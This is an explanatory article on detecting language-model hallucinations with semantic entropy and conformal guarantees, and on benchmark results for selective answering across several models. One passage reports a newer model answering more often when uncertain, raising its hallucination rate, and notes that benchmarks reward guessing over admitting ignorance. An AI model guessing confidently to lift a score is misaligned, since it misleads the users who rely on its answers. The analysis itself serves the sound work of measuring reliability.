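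On questions about a short passage, GPT-4.1-mini's right answers tended to have higher standard semantic entropy than its wrong ones, the reverse of what the method assumes (AUROC 0.45, p ≈ 0.03). The researchers ran many significance tests without correcting for their number, so the reversal may not be real. If it is, withholding the high-entropy answers would have made the remaining ones less accurate.

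### Taking a threshold to a new task

A threshold can fail on a new task because the difficulty changes. Under the formula, it can also fail if the overall error rate stays the same but the proportion of errors that are consistent changes.

Suppose an operator sets a threshold on the weaker model's original task, where it flags 22.8% of answers. On a new task, the same threshold flags 17.4%. That drop could have two very different causes.

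| | Original task | New task, if it is easier | New task, if more errors are consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate before flagging | 20% | 6.2% | 20% |
| Consistent share of errors | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Answers flagged | 22.8% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Error rate among answered questions | 11.9% | 3.4% | 17.7% |

The operator sees only the third row. Fewer flags might mean that the model is doing well, or that it is making just as many errors but repeating them. Grading 100 of the unflagged answers would usually show which, since about three would be wrong in the first case and 18 in the second.

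Other settings also fail to carry over from one task to another. Pawar and colleagues tested the classifiers that combine token probabilities with semantic scores at several sampling temperatures. On ambiguous questions, the average AUROC was 0.70 at temperature 0.5 and 0.46 at 1.2. On questions that combine several facts, it was 0.63 at 0.5 and 0.71 at 1.2. The better temperature for one of these tasks was therefore a poor choice for the other. Pawar and colleagues advise choosing the temperature, the number of samples and the threshold together for each task. They add that even TopK and CoCoA, which need no graded answers for training, need representative data to set their thresholds.

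### What a guarantee requires

Conformal prediction methods turn a risk score into a statistical guarantee, however good or bad the score is. For example, an operator could use them to ensure that a detector misses at most 10% of wrong answers.

1. Grade answers from the task until 99 of them have turned out to be wrong.
2. Sort those 99 by risk score, from lowest to highest.
3. Use the tenth-lowest score as the threshold, and flag every answer that scores at least that much.

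If the next wrong answer comes from the same kind of task, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100. The chance that it falls below the tenth-lowest of the other 99 is at most 10 in 100, so the detector misses it at most 10% of the time. This holds regardless of calibration or how the scores are produced.

The guarantee requires graded answers, often many of them. To find 99 wrong answers from a model that is wrong 5% of the time, someone has to grade about 2,000. Like calibration, the guarantee covers only an average over many questions, so a detector can meet it while missing a much larger share of the errors in one subject than in another.

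Consistent errors make the guarantee useless for semantic entropy. If 40% of the 99 wrong answers have an entropy of zero, the tenth-lowest entropy among them is also zero. The threshold is then zero, so the detector flags every answer, and the guarantee holds only because the system no longer answers anything. A score that can distinguish between unanimous answers, such as one based on token probabilities, might avoid this.

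An operator may prefer a guarantee about the answers users see. If a reviewer grades 300 randomly chosen unflagged answers and finds no errors, the error rate among all unflagged answers is below 1% with 95% confidence. The stronger model in the first table would almost certainly fail this test, because at its error rate of 4.3%, about 13 of the 300 answers would be wrong. Grading more answers would only measure that rate more precisely.

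Both guarantees require the graded questions and the new ones to be like random draws from the same source, so a threshold set on trivia questions guarantees nothing about questions on contracts. Some versions correct for a known difference between the two sets of questions, for example by giving more weight to graded questions that resemble the new ones. They still assume that answers to similar questions with the same score are equally likely to be wrong on both tasks. Checking this requires graded answers from the new task. For a task that nobody has graded, premise 3 supports only an expectation based on other tasks, which is much weaker than a guarantee.

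### Where current models stand

Even without a separate detector, real models already withhold some answers by saying they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives current figures in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The test has 3,000 open questions on subjects including law, health, business and software engineering, and it records each answer as right, wrong, partly right or not attempted.

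The company's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, rather than by the total number of questions. A model that gets 90% of the questions right and the other 10% wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with an admission of ignorance counting as zero.

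At its highest effort setting, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The difference implies that it is wrong on about 12% of the questions and gives no answer or a partly right one on the other 9%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's accuracy is second only to Fable's. If it is below 79%, Astra must also be wrong on at least 12% of the questions.

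Google's Gemini 4 Carbon withholds far more answers. Its hallucination rate at medium effort is 4%, so it gives wrong answers to at most 4% of the questions, whatever its accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that it had the highest score on this test when it came out in October, but three settings of Fable 5.2 now lead with net scores of 64 or more. Carbon's net score is therefore at most 64, which, with a hallucination rate of 4%, means it is right on no more than about 66% of the questions. On at least a third, it gives no answer or only a partly right one.

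Selective answering has improved a great deal in a year. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero on the original version of the test, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version is harder because Artificial Analysis has removed questions that most models could answer.

However, newer models do not always withhold more answers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on this test than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025), which introduced the test, argues that most benchmarks encourage this by rewarding a guess over an admission of ignorance. When only right answers count, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right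 raises the expected score. Under the net score, a guess does so only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Of every 1,000 test questions, Fable gets about 790 right and 120 wrong, so about 13% of its 910 answers are wrong. Suppose a self-consistency detector checks these answers, again with a 90% hit rate on arbitrary errors and a 15% false-alarm rate. It would withhold about 118 right answers whatever the consistent share, but the number of errors it removes would depend on that share.

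| Consistent share of errors | Wrong answers withheld | Error rate among answers still shown |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65 | 7.6% |
| 70% | 32 | 11.5% |
| 90% | 11 | 14.0% |

In the last row, the error rate is higher than it was without the detector. We don't know which row is closest to the truth, because Artificial Analysis asks each question only once. A model that declines to answer when its samples would vary has already removed many of its arbitrary errors, which would make the consistent share high. But in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, inviting models to admit ignorance also removed most of the persistent, confident errors. Asking Fable each of the roughly 360 questions it got wrong ten more times would directly estimate the consistent share.
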